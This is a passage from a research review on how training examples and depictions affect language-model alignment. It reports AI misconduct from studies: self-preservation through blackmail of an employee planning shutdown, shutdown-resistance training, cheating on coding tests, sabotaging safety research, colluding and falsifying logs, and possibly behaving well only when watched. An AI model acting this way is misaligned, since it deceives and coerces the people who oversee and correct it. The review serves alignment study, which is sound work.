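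The model gave risky advice in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent for a model given the same kind of prompt but not the documents. Across six tests of broader misbehaviour, its average rate was 17 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other model. It still picked up harmless habits from the same examples. When the risky advice in them was in German, for instance, the model also answered in German outside the quarantine.

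On risky advice, ordinary inoculation prompting did better than the special documents, and on the broader tests it did about as well. The documents had an advantage only in a version of the experiment that rewarded models solely for dangerous advice. There, the model trained on documents about the widest range of misconduct stayed well behaved in every repetition, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. When the reward also covered following precise instructions, inoculation prompting again did better.

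The documents' effect was also hard to reproduce in models of other sizes. It was inconsistent at 30 billion parameters, and at 550 billion the documents reduced broad misbehaviour but had little effect on risky advice. Adding more documents did not always help. In separate runs with the 120-billion-parameter model, the rate of risky advice fell to 26 per cent with 300 million tokens but rose to 38 per cent with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that, with enough repetition, a model may learn the bad behaviour in the documents better than the condition attached to it.

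The quarantine also didn't fully contain the risky advice. Telling the model in ordinary words that it was "in quarantine mode", without the special token, raised the rate of such advice from 21 to 51 per cent. Documents that confined something harmless to the quarantine, such as constant talk of baking, still reduced broad misbehaviour by about 13 points on average, compared with about 20 for the documents on unsafe behaviour. Much of the benefit may therefore come from teaching the model that its behaviour depends on the setting, rather than from what the documents say about misconduct.

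### Penalising bad text

A penalty uses a bad example to tell the model what to avoid. The commonest form is preference tuning. In a popular version called direct preference optimisation, the loss for each pair of answers is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{P(g)}{P_0(g)} - \ln\frac{P(b)}{P_0(b)}\right]\right)$$

Here *g* is the better answer and *b* the worse one, *P* is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, *P*₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls whenever the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one, even if both become less likely. The bad answer is useful because it isolates the feature the developer wants to change. For example, the two answers may be equally fluent and differ only in that one invents a fact.

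Negative-only reinforcement does not use the better answer. The model writes its own answers, and training lowers the probability of the bad ones. Suppose a model has a 0.6 probability of complying with a harmful request, 0.3 of refusing and 0.1 of changing the subject. A penalty for complying lowers that response's score in proportion to 0.4, the combined probability of the other two, and raises their scores in proportion to 0.3 and 0.1. With a step of one unit, the new probabilities are about 0.44 for complying, 0.44 for refusing and 0.12 for changing the subject.

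Most of the lost probability has gone to refusing, because refusing was already the likeliest alternative. If the model's second choice had been another harmful answer, the penalty would have made that answer more likely instead. A penalty therefore depends on the model already having a good alternative, which good examples can supply.

Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that it also helps if the model has already been trained on examples of the bad behaviour. Preference tuning lowered the clean model's toxicity on Toxigen only from 41.4 to 38.9, but lowered it from 49.5 to 27.5 in the model trained on data with 10 per cent 4chan text. Supervised fine-tuning, which only imitates good answers, left the two models almost level, at 39.3 and 37.6. The toxic text therefore helped much more when tuning included worse answers as well as better ones.

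Developers can apply penalties in pretraining too. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) took a small model near the end of its pretraining and replaced about 5 per cent of the remaining 4 billion tokens with Reddit discussions containing toxic comments. In one version they set the loss on the toxic words to zero. The model still read those words and used them to predict the harmless replies that followed, but training did not reward it for predicting the toxic words.

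In another version, they penalised the model for giving probability to the most toxic words. For each such word, they added −ln(1 − *P*) to the loss, where *P* is the probability the model gives it. A probability of 0.1 adds 0.11 and a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30, so the penalty falls mainly on toxic words that the model would be likely to produce.

Both versions made the model better at recognising toxic comments than ordinary training on the same discussions did, without making it write more of them. Training on only the harmless comments did not bring this improvement. The penalty made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit comments, but ignoring the toxic words did not. These methods build into training a distinction similar to Bandura's between learning an act and performing it.

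### Leaving bad demonstrations in

Bad examples have their most dramatic effects when a developer trains a finished assistant on them without any label or penalty. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests that an assistant answers with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither secure code nor insecure code framed as educational had this effect. A teacher may have good reason to show insecure code, so the effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant as well as on the code.

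In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. They wrote sets of 6,000 questions and answers on subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on the matching correct answers did not. A model fine-tuned only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

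The effect can be large even in models of modest size. Wang and colleagues report that Edward Turner and colleagues got misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time from a model with 14 billion parameters, while 99 per cent of its answers remained coherent. The effect also appears when a model has no examples to copy. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, and it too became misaligned. References to playing a "bad boy" character sometimes appeared in its written reasoning.

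*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes how Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues first trained models on factual text about ways to cheat in programming tasks, then rewarded them in tasks where cheating was possible. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same time they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. An inoculation-type instruction reduced the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour. The models learned how to cheat from the text, much as the descriptions of Pangolin led a model to try answering in German, and the reward made cheating a habit.

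Researchers still dispute how general the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models. It tended to appear late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping earlier often avoided it. But larger models were more susceptible, which is concerning because commercial models are generally larger still.

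*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that a model trained on bad examples misbehaves more on prompts that it represents internally as more similar to the training prompts. The type of misconduct also depends on the examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that training on insecure code tends to lead to seeking control and violating privacy, while training on bad advice leads to harmful recommendations. A mixture of characters and more local habits explains these differences better than a single evil character taking over the model.

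### How much good data prevents or reverses the damage

Good examples do surprisingly little when mixed with bad ones. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the proportion that were bad. For health advice, making 25 per cent of the answers subtly wrong was enough to cause mild misalignment, so 4,500 correct answers did not cancel out 1,500 wrong ones. For code, it took 75 per cent bad examples. An internal pattern associated with toxic characters became more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, although no misconduct appeared in the tests at that level.

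Good examples work much faster when they come after the bad ones. After 6,000 pieces of insecure code had made a GPT-4o model misaligned, only about 120 examples of secure code brought its misaligned answers down to 0.1 per cent, a single ambiguous case. The same amount of correct health advice brought them down to 0.5 per cent. The model given health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, so the advice had removed the broad misconduct more thoroughly than the insecure coding that caused it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) mentions further work that found several quick ways to restore such models.

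GPT-4o had already been trained extensively as a helpful assistant before it was trained on the 6,000 bad examples, so the 120 good examples that undid their effect were restoring behaviour it had learned before. The good examples also came last. For both reasons, the result doesn't show that a good example is 50 times as powerful as a bad one. A fair comparison would need the smallest number of bad examples that misaligns a good model and the smallest number of good examples that improves a model that was never well behaved.

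### Whether narrow good training spreads as widely

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to test whether good behaviour learned in one area spreads to others, as bad behaviour can when a model trained on bad car advice starts recommending robbery. They replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual training with health conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by about 11 percentage points on average. In a set of impossible coding tasks, it avoided cheating 40 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for a model with the same amount of ordinary training.

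The improvement depended on the reward, not only on showing the model situations that call for good conduct. In a related experiment with conversations on many subjects, the team kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, and the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. The model trained on many subjects did refuse more often, in 2.7 per cent of everyday chats compared with 1.5 per cent, but it still did better when the team compared only questions that both models had answered.

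This training also seems to limit emergent misalignment. When the team then trained models to give bad medical advice, a general alignment score fell by 0.08 for the model with beneficial training and by 0.36 for the comparison model. The two models' medical scores fell by more similar amounts. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning in general may explain the difference. Tice and colleagues found that good documents in pretraining did not consistently protect against emergent misalignment.

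Training a model on safe answers in one category can also make it safer in others. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, began with a small model that gave unsafe responses to more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. They trained it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers to requests from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. Even the least successful version reduced harmful responses across all categories by about 56 percentage points. Training on a representative mix of categories worked better, so the effect of training on one category generalised widely but not completely.

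We can't tell from these numbers whether good or bad training spreads further. GPT-4o almost always behaved well at the start, so bad examples could change it much more than good ones could. Del Pinal and colleagues began with a model that almost always behaved badly, so the opposite was true. Their test also consisted of harmful requests, and a model could score perfectly on it by refusing everything. Refusal may generalise more easily than good judgement.

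Training on good examples can also lead models to apply the behaviour in contexts where it does harm. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports training models on behaviour that was right in one context and testing them in another where it was wrong. In tests of gender equality, misalignment rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent to 29–51 per cent. The training examples were all good, but they did not show where the behaviour should stop. To take an invented example, a model that learns to ask about a patient's sex before recommending a dose might start asking job applicants about theirs.

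### Demonstrations are stronger than depictions

Emergent misalignment is the strongest evidence that bad examples can be highly formative, but the examples are demonstrations, in which the model is trained to give bad advice as the assistant. This training usually comes after post-training has established the assistant's role, and little or no later training corrects it. A story about a deceptive AI can influence the assistant only indirectly.

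Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples would total less than 2 million tokens if each ran to 300. Tice and colleagues' bad documents came to more than 5 billion tokens when spread throughout training, yet raised the misalignment rate by only 6 points. The tests and models were different, so these figures cannot be used to calculate how many depictions have the same effect as one demonstration, but the difference in the amount of text is too large to disregard.

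The quarantine experiment allows a closer comparison because it used the same model for both kinds of example. After training on 300 million tokens about AIs that misbehave in quarantine, then on ordinary conversations, the model gave no risky advice in the tests and misbehaved in 2 per cent of the broader tests. When it was trained on the 18,447 demonstrations and none of those documents, it gave risky advice in 49 per cent of the tests and misbehaved in 41 per cent of the broader ones. The documents described the bad behaviour as belonging only in quarantine, so unlabelled stories might have done more damage.

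## What a good example has to contain

Six thousand bad demonstrations can make a well-behaved assistant broadly harmful. But when Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic used ten thousand good ones to correct a Claude model that sometimes resorted to blackmail, its behaviour barely improved. They then varied what the good examples contained, and some versions worked far better than others. The difference could come from what the character does, the reasons it gives, the kind of character it is, or how closely its situation resembles the test.

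The tests were honeypots, scenarios that give a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model handles a company's email and learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Kutasov and colleagues report in a shorter version of their post that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96 per cent of cases. Other honeypots let the model sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

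Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, they suggest, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and does what it has learned to expect of AIs in such stories. Consistent with this explanation, the model misbehaved less in one honeypot when the scenario called it Claude than when it had another name. They suspect it learned those expectations from science fiction, but they never removed science fiction or any other bad depictions from the training text. Their experiments therefore compare different kinds of good example, and can't show whether adding good examples works better than removing bad ones.

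### Good conduct with and without reasons

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations like those in the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of honeypots, scenarios that give a model an opportunity to do harm, and recorded the model's responses. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined the opportunity lowered Sonnet 4's average misalignment rate across three test honeypots from 22 to 15 per cent.

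They then collected new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt and deleted the instruction before training. The most successful instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3 per cent. Results were similar when every set contained 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

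The model declines in both kinds of transcript, but in different ways. In a sample without the instruction, an AI that assesses damage to ships spends most of its response on a rival system's dangerous mistakes, then refuses in a sentence or two to sabotage it. In a sample with the instruction, an AI facing an unfair performance comparison works through its obligations, including its opposition to deception, and decides to raise the problem through proper channels. (This reasoning is part of the response that users see. The researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning.)

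Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. However, the instruction could have changed more than the reasons, because the second AI also acts differently from the first by objecting openly to the unfair comparison.

Training on the ordinary transcripts may also have changed the model little, because they were its own responses, of a kind it already gave most of the time, and it could already predict them well. The other responses would have been harder to predict once the instruction was removed, so they could have changed the model more for that reason alone.

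In another variation, the researchers placed an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved responses during training, which strengthened the improvement. This is inoculation prompting in reverse. The character formula suggests that it works because behaving well despite the instruction is stronger evidence of good character. In the earlier example, one good act in a risky situation raises the loyal assistant's weight from 0.80 to 0.94. If the loyal assistant still behaves well 90 per cent of the time under a ruthless instruction, and the schemer only 5 per cent, the same act raises that weight from 0.80 to 0.99.

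### Advice to people facing dilemmas

The most efficient examples were chats in which a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gave advice. The assistant itself faced no temptation. Three million tokens of these chats worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

| Examples added | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
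| Test-like scenarios, ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, more ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

Claude wrote the advice examples based on Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think, behave and weigh competing goals. The researchers divided the constitution into sections. For each section, Claude invented a difficult situation, drafted the user's message and improved it. Claude then answered the message with instructions to follow the constitution, reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section, and rewrote the answer to fit that section more closely.

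In one example, a security specialist for a power grid asks an assistant how much automated defences should be able to affect the network without human approval. The assistant declines to choose a figure, because it doesn't know the grid and the decision belongs to the people responsible for it. It suggests letting software take easily reversible measures immediately, but having a person approve anything that could seriously disrupt service.

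Without the final rewrite of the answers, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent, barely better than with no added examples. Leaving out the step that improved the user's message raised the rate only to 2 per cent, an increase within the margin of error. The unrevised answers addressed the same kinds of dilemma and came from a model already instructed to follow the constitution, so the right subject and a general attempt at good advice were not enough. The researchers did not separate the rewrite's changes to the advice from its changes to the reasons.

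In the test-like scenarios, by contrast, adding an instruction lowered the rate to 3 per cent without any rewriting. Similarity to the test may therefore compensate for weaker answers. But this comparison is only suggestive, because the test-like set also contained about ten times as much text and used a different instruction.

The advice examples contained no refusals to blackmail for the model to copy, so to improve on the honeypots it had to apply something more general, such as a way of weighing obligations or a view of the assistant's character. The model trained on advice also had the best overall misbehaviour score in a broader automated assessment, ahead of models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

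Training a model on situations like those in a test can make it look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after Anthropic trained it on such scenarios, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. According to Kutasov and colleagues, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in this test. Anthropic changed much else in its safety training over the same period, so we can't tell from these results how much the advice or the stories contributed.

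### Separating the reasons from everything else

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) describes a much smaller experiment on giving reasons for a trivial habit. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box. The model then boxed only 10.3 per cent of its answers to other questions, but 94.5 per cent when each training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer.

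Sentences that did not mention boxing also helped. When the researchers replaced the statement with a remark that this was one question from a larger set, the model boxed 62.5 per cent of its answers to other questions. Other filler sentences gave lower figures, down to 21.5 per cent. Filler therefore achieved between about 13 and 62 per cent of the improvement, and de la Fuente and Conmy could not explain why. They acknowledge that even the successful sentence states a rule without giving a reason for it.

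Their experiment on animal welfare came closer to separating actions from reasons. One set of answers gave practical advice and explained it partly through concern for animals. Another set kept the recommendations but replaced that concern with ordinary practical reasons. On 200 new prompts, models trained on the first set expressed more concern for animals than models trained on the second. This supports the claim about reasons, but the score measured only expressed concern, which the researchers had removed from the second set. A better test would measure whether the two models recommend different actions.

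Giving reasons can strengthen bad behaviour too. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model on answers that resisted shutdown, and its arguments for its own survival were strongest when those answers included detailed reasons why its continued operation mattered. Including reasons therefore doesn't automatically make good examples more influential than bad ones. A villain who argues persuasively for deceiving people might influence a model more than one who deceives them without giving reasons.

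### Documents that describe a character

Anthropic also tried teaching the constitution directly, through synthetic documents such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. Kutasov and colleagues converted the same material into chats in which the assistant answers questions about its values, and found that the documents taught the facts better. They suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, while training on a chat that contains new information might teach the model that the assistant makes things up. The advantage of documents was less clear on open-ended questions about values.

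The most effective documents imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might write about their country's constitution. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less often. But even after training on high-quality chats, the models still answered questions about Claude's beliefs differently from questions about their own. A model can evidently learn a description of a good character without fully treating that character as itself.

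Documents can have an effect without preaching. Those used in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) described animal welfare as something that competent institutions take into account, and empathy for other creatures as something that helpful, honest AIs naturally develop, but they never told the model to care about animals. After training on about 3,000 of these documents, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 per cent after training on questions and compassionate answers. However, the documents supplied about 27 times as many tokens for the model to learn from, so the format may not explain the difference.

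The wording of a document may also matter. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites evidence that models can learn facts imperfectly when documents contain negations. If the same applies to conduct, a report that an AI did not deceive its owner may teach less than a report that it told the owner the truth. According to the paper, evidence is mixed on whether the effects of such training survive post-training.

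### Stories about admirable AIs

Stories can show a character's reasons and feelings without having the assistant explain itself in a chat. In their first test of this idea, Kutasov and colleagues prompted a base model to write openly fictional stories about superintelligent AIs that follow the constitution. They then trained another base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by ordinary chats. This model misbehaved significantly less in the honeypots than one trained only on the chats, although the researchers had not aimed the stories at blackmail or the other tests.

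For a larger test, the researchers wrote about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, in which an AI shows good "mental health". The AI sets boundaries, deals with self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, while the narrator describes its thoughts and feelings. Many of the stories were about ordinary, challenging conversations with users. The researchers reasoned that models learn about character mainly from human psychology, so a psychologically healthy AI might generalise as a healthy person would. Adding these stories to the constitution documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour in honeypot tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

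A large set of constitution documents with an emphasis on positive stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The earlier experiment averaged three honeypots and started from a finished assistant, so its fall from 22 to 3 per cent isn't directly comparable. On the log-odds scale, the two improvements are about the same size (2.1 and 2.2). But the first is the combined effect of the documents and the stories, so it can't be credited to the stories alone.

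Kutasov and colleagues believe the psychological material in the stories is important, but accept that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work. They do not report a comparison with similar stories that lack this material, or with stories that have no moral content.

A neutral comparison matters because stories can change a model in ways their writers did not intend. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on stories in which people argue for helping either those alive today or future generations. In the comparison group, the researchers assigned prestigious universities to the two sides at random so that neither had an advantage. The model's preference for a charity focused on the future still rose from 16 to 69 per cent.

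### Why general stories did worse in another experiment

Tice and colleagues also tried two sets of fiction. For the first, they rewrote classics to include a good AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The second featured an invented entity, named by a special token, that followed a list of constitutional principles. They added each set to midtraining in models whose training text they had filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Both sets did much worse than documents about AIs in situations like those in the test.

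The texts differed greatly in length. These averages come from dividing the total number of tokens by the number of texts.

| Text | Number of texts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues: targeted documents | 680,000 | 740 |
| Tice and colleagues: classic fiction with a good AI | 5,219 | 169,000 |
| Tice and colleagues: stories about an invented entity | 28,872 | 12,000 |
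| Kutasov and colleagues: "mental health" stories | 12,000 | 2,500 |

The rewritten classics contained more text than the targeted documents, but there were less than a hundredth as many of them. Most of their text described scenery, plot and characters other than the AI, which was often not the main character. Tice and colleagues give this low density of text about the AI as one possible reason for the poor result. It would also help explain why Anthropic's much shorter stories did better, since each was about how an AI thinks and behaves.

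Another possible reason is that the targeted documents closely matched the test. Tice and colleagues think this may be the main reason. Anthropic's results show that a close match isn't necessary, because neither its stories nor its advice examples were aimed at the honeypots. But a close match could still explain much of the gap between the two kinds of text in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

Model size may also matter. Tice and colleagues suspect that a model as small as theirs cannot easily apply a lesson from a gentle story to a dilemma about seizing power. This is plausible, since Berglund and colleagues found that larger models were better at acting on descriptions of chatbots. Anthropic used commercial models and trained them on ordinary chats after the stories and before the test. Tice and colleagues tested their story models before any post-training, so those models had less opportunity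 to connect a character in a story with the assistant.

It is harder to tell whether including reasons matters. Anthropic's stories described the AI's thinking as it made decisions, while a companion in someone else's adventure may do good without explaining why. But the targeted documents also included the AI's reasons for rejecting the harmful option, so any advantage they had could come from the reasons, their density or their similarity to the test. To isolate the effect of reasons, researchers would need to train one model on short stories about everyday situations that include the AI's reasons, and an identical model on the same stories with the reasons replaced by other text of equal length.

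On present evidence, the rewritten classics most likely failed because of their low density and their distance from the test, so the experiment is not good evidence that fiction in general is a poor way to teach a model.

### Which characters a model learns from

Good conduct may also have more influence when it comes from a character who resembles the assistant. In *Story Imprinting*, researchers trained the model Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which helpful characters began talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters began talking about crows. A second version swapped the two topics. In ordinary chats afterwards, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit about 50 per cent of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10 per cent.

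The relevant resemblance isn't always obvious. Another experiment used two sets of stories that differed only in the name of the university the character had links to. GPT-4.1 adopted a habit in 49.6 per cent of cases when the university was elite and in 21.7 per cent when it was less prestigious.

Narration alone can also have an effect, which supports Anthropic's decision to describe its characters' inner lives. In one set of stories, characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested they enjoyed the work. In another, they gave equally good advice but seemed to dislike it. The characters never stated a preference. When later asked to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, the model chose the spreadsheet 66 per cent of the time after the first set, 16 per cent after the second and 43 per cent after neutral stories.

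These habits and preferences were arbitrary, so the experiments do not show that models learn honesty or restraint in the same way. In the training data, the assistant also wrote each story at a user's request, which is closer to a demonstration than ordinary reading is. But the effect of resemblance largely reappeared in a base model trained on the stories as plain text.

If resemblance also matters for moral conduct, it should make some bad characters more influential, as well as good ones. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a normally helpful person giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The trained model then gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations when the user insulted it, and in none when the user stayed polite. A courteous, capable computer that turns against its crew may therefore be a worse influence on an assistant than an obvious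 monster.

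## Whether the effect lasts and carries over to real tasks

Experimenters usually test a model soon after training it on the depictions, often with questions that resemble them. A commercial model goes through much more training before anyone uses it, and its work may not resemble the documents at all. Tice and colleagues found that documents depicting good behaviour still helped after supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, but they used no reinforcement learning and tested only written dilemmas. Other groups have since tested beyond these limits, and their results conflict.

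### The same documents in a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI reported a test on a model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model it released in 2025. The researchers made three versions of a model that had finished ordinary pretraining. They trained one on 230,000 of the good documents from the original experiment (about 340 million tokens), trained another on the same number of the bad ones, and gave the third, a baseline, neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training, which could have hidden or exaggerated the documents' effects. The three versions turned out about equally capable.

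On the original multiple-choice dilemmas, the good-document version scored highest, followed by the baseline and then the bad-document version, as expected. The gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and smaller still on the held-out dilemmas. All three versions also chose the good option far more often than the original models had, so the good documents had less room to help. The researchers write in their summary that the harm from bad documents tends to disappear with reasoning training, although the bad-document version's score rose during reinforcement learning and then fell again.

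The chat tests were less like the documents. They included conversations adapted from real ChatGPT traffic in which models tend to deceive, questions about the model's own goals, and a version of the blackmail scenario. The model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents scored about the same on five of the seven tests. The first did better on blackmail, and the second did better on a benchmark of hard trade-offs that affect people's well-being. Both scored at least as well as the baseline on every chat test.

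The agent tests measured what the models did while carrying out tasks. Some, from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gave the models chances to break rules in secret. Others set programming problems with tests that no honest solution could pass. On average, the three versions of the model did not differ significantly. The version trained on good documents behaved best in tests of colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, but worst in one that involved checking a long document.

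Scores on the multiple-choice dilemmas kept their expected order after reasoning training, so the documents still had some influence. The main problem was that this influence did not carry over to the chat and agent tests, where further reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the documents had, even though none of it rewarded good conduct.

### Whether the subject matters more than the example

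Good and bad documents both helped in chat, compared with no documents. OpenAI's researchers suggest that the subject of the documents may have mattered more there than how the AI in them behaved. They call this a salience effect, meaning that the documents made AI alignment more prominent for the model. One sample document outlines a film in which an AI that monitors another AI's code chooses to be honest. Another is a news feature about an AI monitor that keeps quiet about a security flaw. A model could learn from either one what a monitor is for and that keeping quiet about a flaw counts as a failure.

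The researchers also suggest that salience could help a model learn good conduct from fewer examples during reinforcement learning. This would resemble the finding that some toxic text made a model easier to correct. The suggestion does not fit this experiment neatly, because the rewards were for solving problems rather than for behaving well. Still, scores on every chat test except blackmail improved as reinforcement learning went on.

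The salience hypothesis is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The baseline model had no extra training, so training it on 340 million tokens about another subject might also have helped. Many of the bad documents condemn what the AI did, so the two sets may have taught similar lessons about right and wrong. If they did, the similar results don't show that such lessons are unimportant. A better test would add a model trained on neutral text and another trained on stories that present the misconduct as admirable.

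A less welcome possibility is that the documents taught the models to recognise tests. Many of the documents describe researchers monitoring AIs, and a model that suspects someone is watching may behave well for that reason alone. The study's researchers raise this possibility but did not measure it.

If the hypothesis is right, whether a depiction shows good or bad behaviour matters mainly in situations similar to the one depicted. In other situations, a model would benefit from training text that covers the subject either way, so a developer who removed every depiction of bad behaviour could lose some of that benefit.

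### A motive that a few examples can override

Sid Baines, Jonathan Bostock and colleagues tested the method under harder conditions in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, published in September 2026. They invented a world in which AI clerks decide which crew should sail each trading voyage. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a charter. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill for the voyage and has made fewer than three voyages that week. Among the qualifying crews, the one with the fewest voyages that year has priority. Another set describes clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They trained a control model on unrelated text.

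After some general training as assistants, the models learned the clerk's job from 8,192 worked examples. In every example, the crew the charter favoured was also the cheapest, so the examples did not reveal the clerk's motive. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the charter favoured a more expensive crew.

The largest model, with 110 billion parameters, followed the charter in 90 per cent of these cases after training on 190 million tokens about it, compared with 37 per cent for its control. The documents had influenced the model's choices where the examples left them open. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the clerk violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew, the rate fell to 13 per cent. Increasing the documents to a billion tokens raised it only to 17 per cent.

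The table shows how often each model followed the charter. The smallest model was trained on 50 million tokens about the charter, and the other two on 190 million.

| Model and documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% choose the cheapest crew | 2% follow the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters, unrelated text | 22% | 8% | 65% |
| 12 billion parameters, charter documents | 65% | 9% | 88% |
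| 27 billion parameters, unrelated text | 43% | 10% | 85% |
| 27 billion parameters, charter documents | 75% | 5% | 91% |
| 110 billion parameters, unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| 110 billion parameters, charter documents | 90% | 13% | 92% |

The last column gives an unusually direct comparison of depictions and demonstrations. In the 27-billion-parameter model, 164 demonstrations of following the charter raised the rate from 43 to 85 per cent, while 190 million tokens of documents raised it only to 75. The two did equally well in the smallest model, and the documents did better in the largest.

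The character formula helps to explain why such a small number of examples made a difference. An ambiguous example can't change the odds between a charter clerk and a thrifty one, because both would choose the same crew. Suppose the documents have given the charter clerk a weight of 0.9, and each clerk acts out of character 5 per cent of the time. One example of choosing the cheap crew would cut that weight to 0.32, and a second would cut it to about 0.02. Real models learn more slowly, but only the 164 examples gave any evidence of the clerk's motive.

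The documents kept some of their influence in the largest model, though its advantage over the control shrank from 2.7 to 1.0 on the log-odds scale when the examples included conflicting ones. The smaller models kept almost none of that influence. The conflicting examples also made the largest model more sensitive to price, so it was more likely to abandon the charter when the charter's choice cost more.

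Conversation alone would not have revealed the change in the models' behaviour. The model that followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the one that followed it 13 per cent of the time recalled its clauses about equally well. Their answers were also about equally likely to express a preference for following a rule over making more money.

A developer can't check every example in a commercial post-training set, so some will probably reward conduct that the documents discourage. But this experiment may exaggerate the danger. Choosing the cheapest crew is reasonable for a clerk, and the charter existed only in the synthetic documents. Honesty, by contrast, has support throughout ordinary text, so a few contrary examples might weaken it less. The researchers also ran most versions of the experiment only once.

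### Rules that later examples never show

Developers hope that documents will guide a model in situations that post-training doesn't cover. Baines and colleagues tested this by leaving two of the charter's seven clauses out of the worked examples. These were the weekly limit on voyages and a tie-breaker that favours crews with more deferrals that quarter. This time every example followed the charter, and the models learned the other five clauses almost perfectly whether or not they had read about them.

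In cases that depended on the missing clauses, the 110-billion-parameter model chose correctly 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for its control. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the rates were 37 and 26 per cent. The documents clearly helped the larger model, but it still got almost half of these cases wrong.

Some of that help came from documents that work through a particular case. In one memo, four crews have made the same number of voyages and waited equally long, and the writer explains why the crew with the most deferrals should go next. The researchers replaced such documents for the two missing clauses with an equal amount of text describing the clauses in general terms. They write that the benefit was "reduced by a factor of 0.73" in the larger model and 0.35 in the smaller. This could mean that the larger model lost 73 per cent of its 34-point gain, leaving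 about 9 points, or kept 73 per cent, leaving about 25.

In a separate test on the 12-billion-parameter model, with ambiguous examples, the usual documents raised the rate of following the charter from 22 to 65 per cent. Documents without worked cases for any clause raised it only to 37 per cent, about a third of the gain. Showing an AI applying a rule therefore seems to teach a model considerably more than describing the rule. This complicates Anthropic's conclusion that reasons matter more than actions, although it also found that teaching both together worked best.

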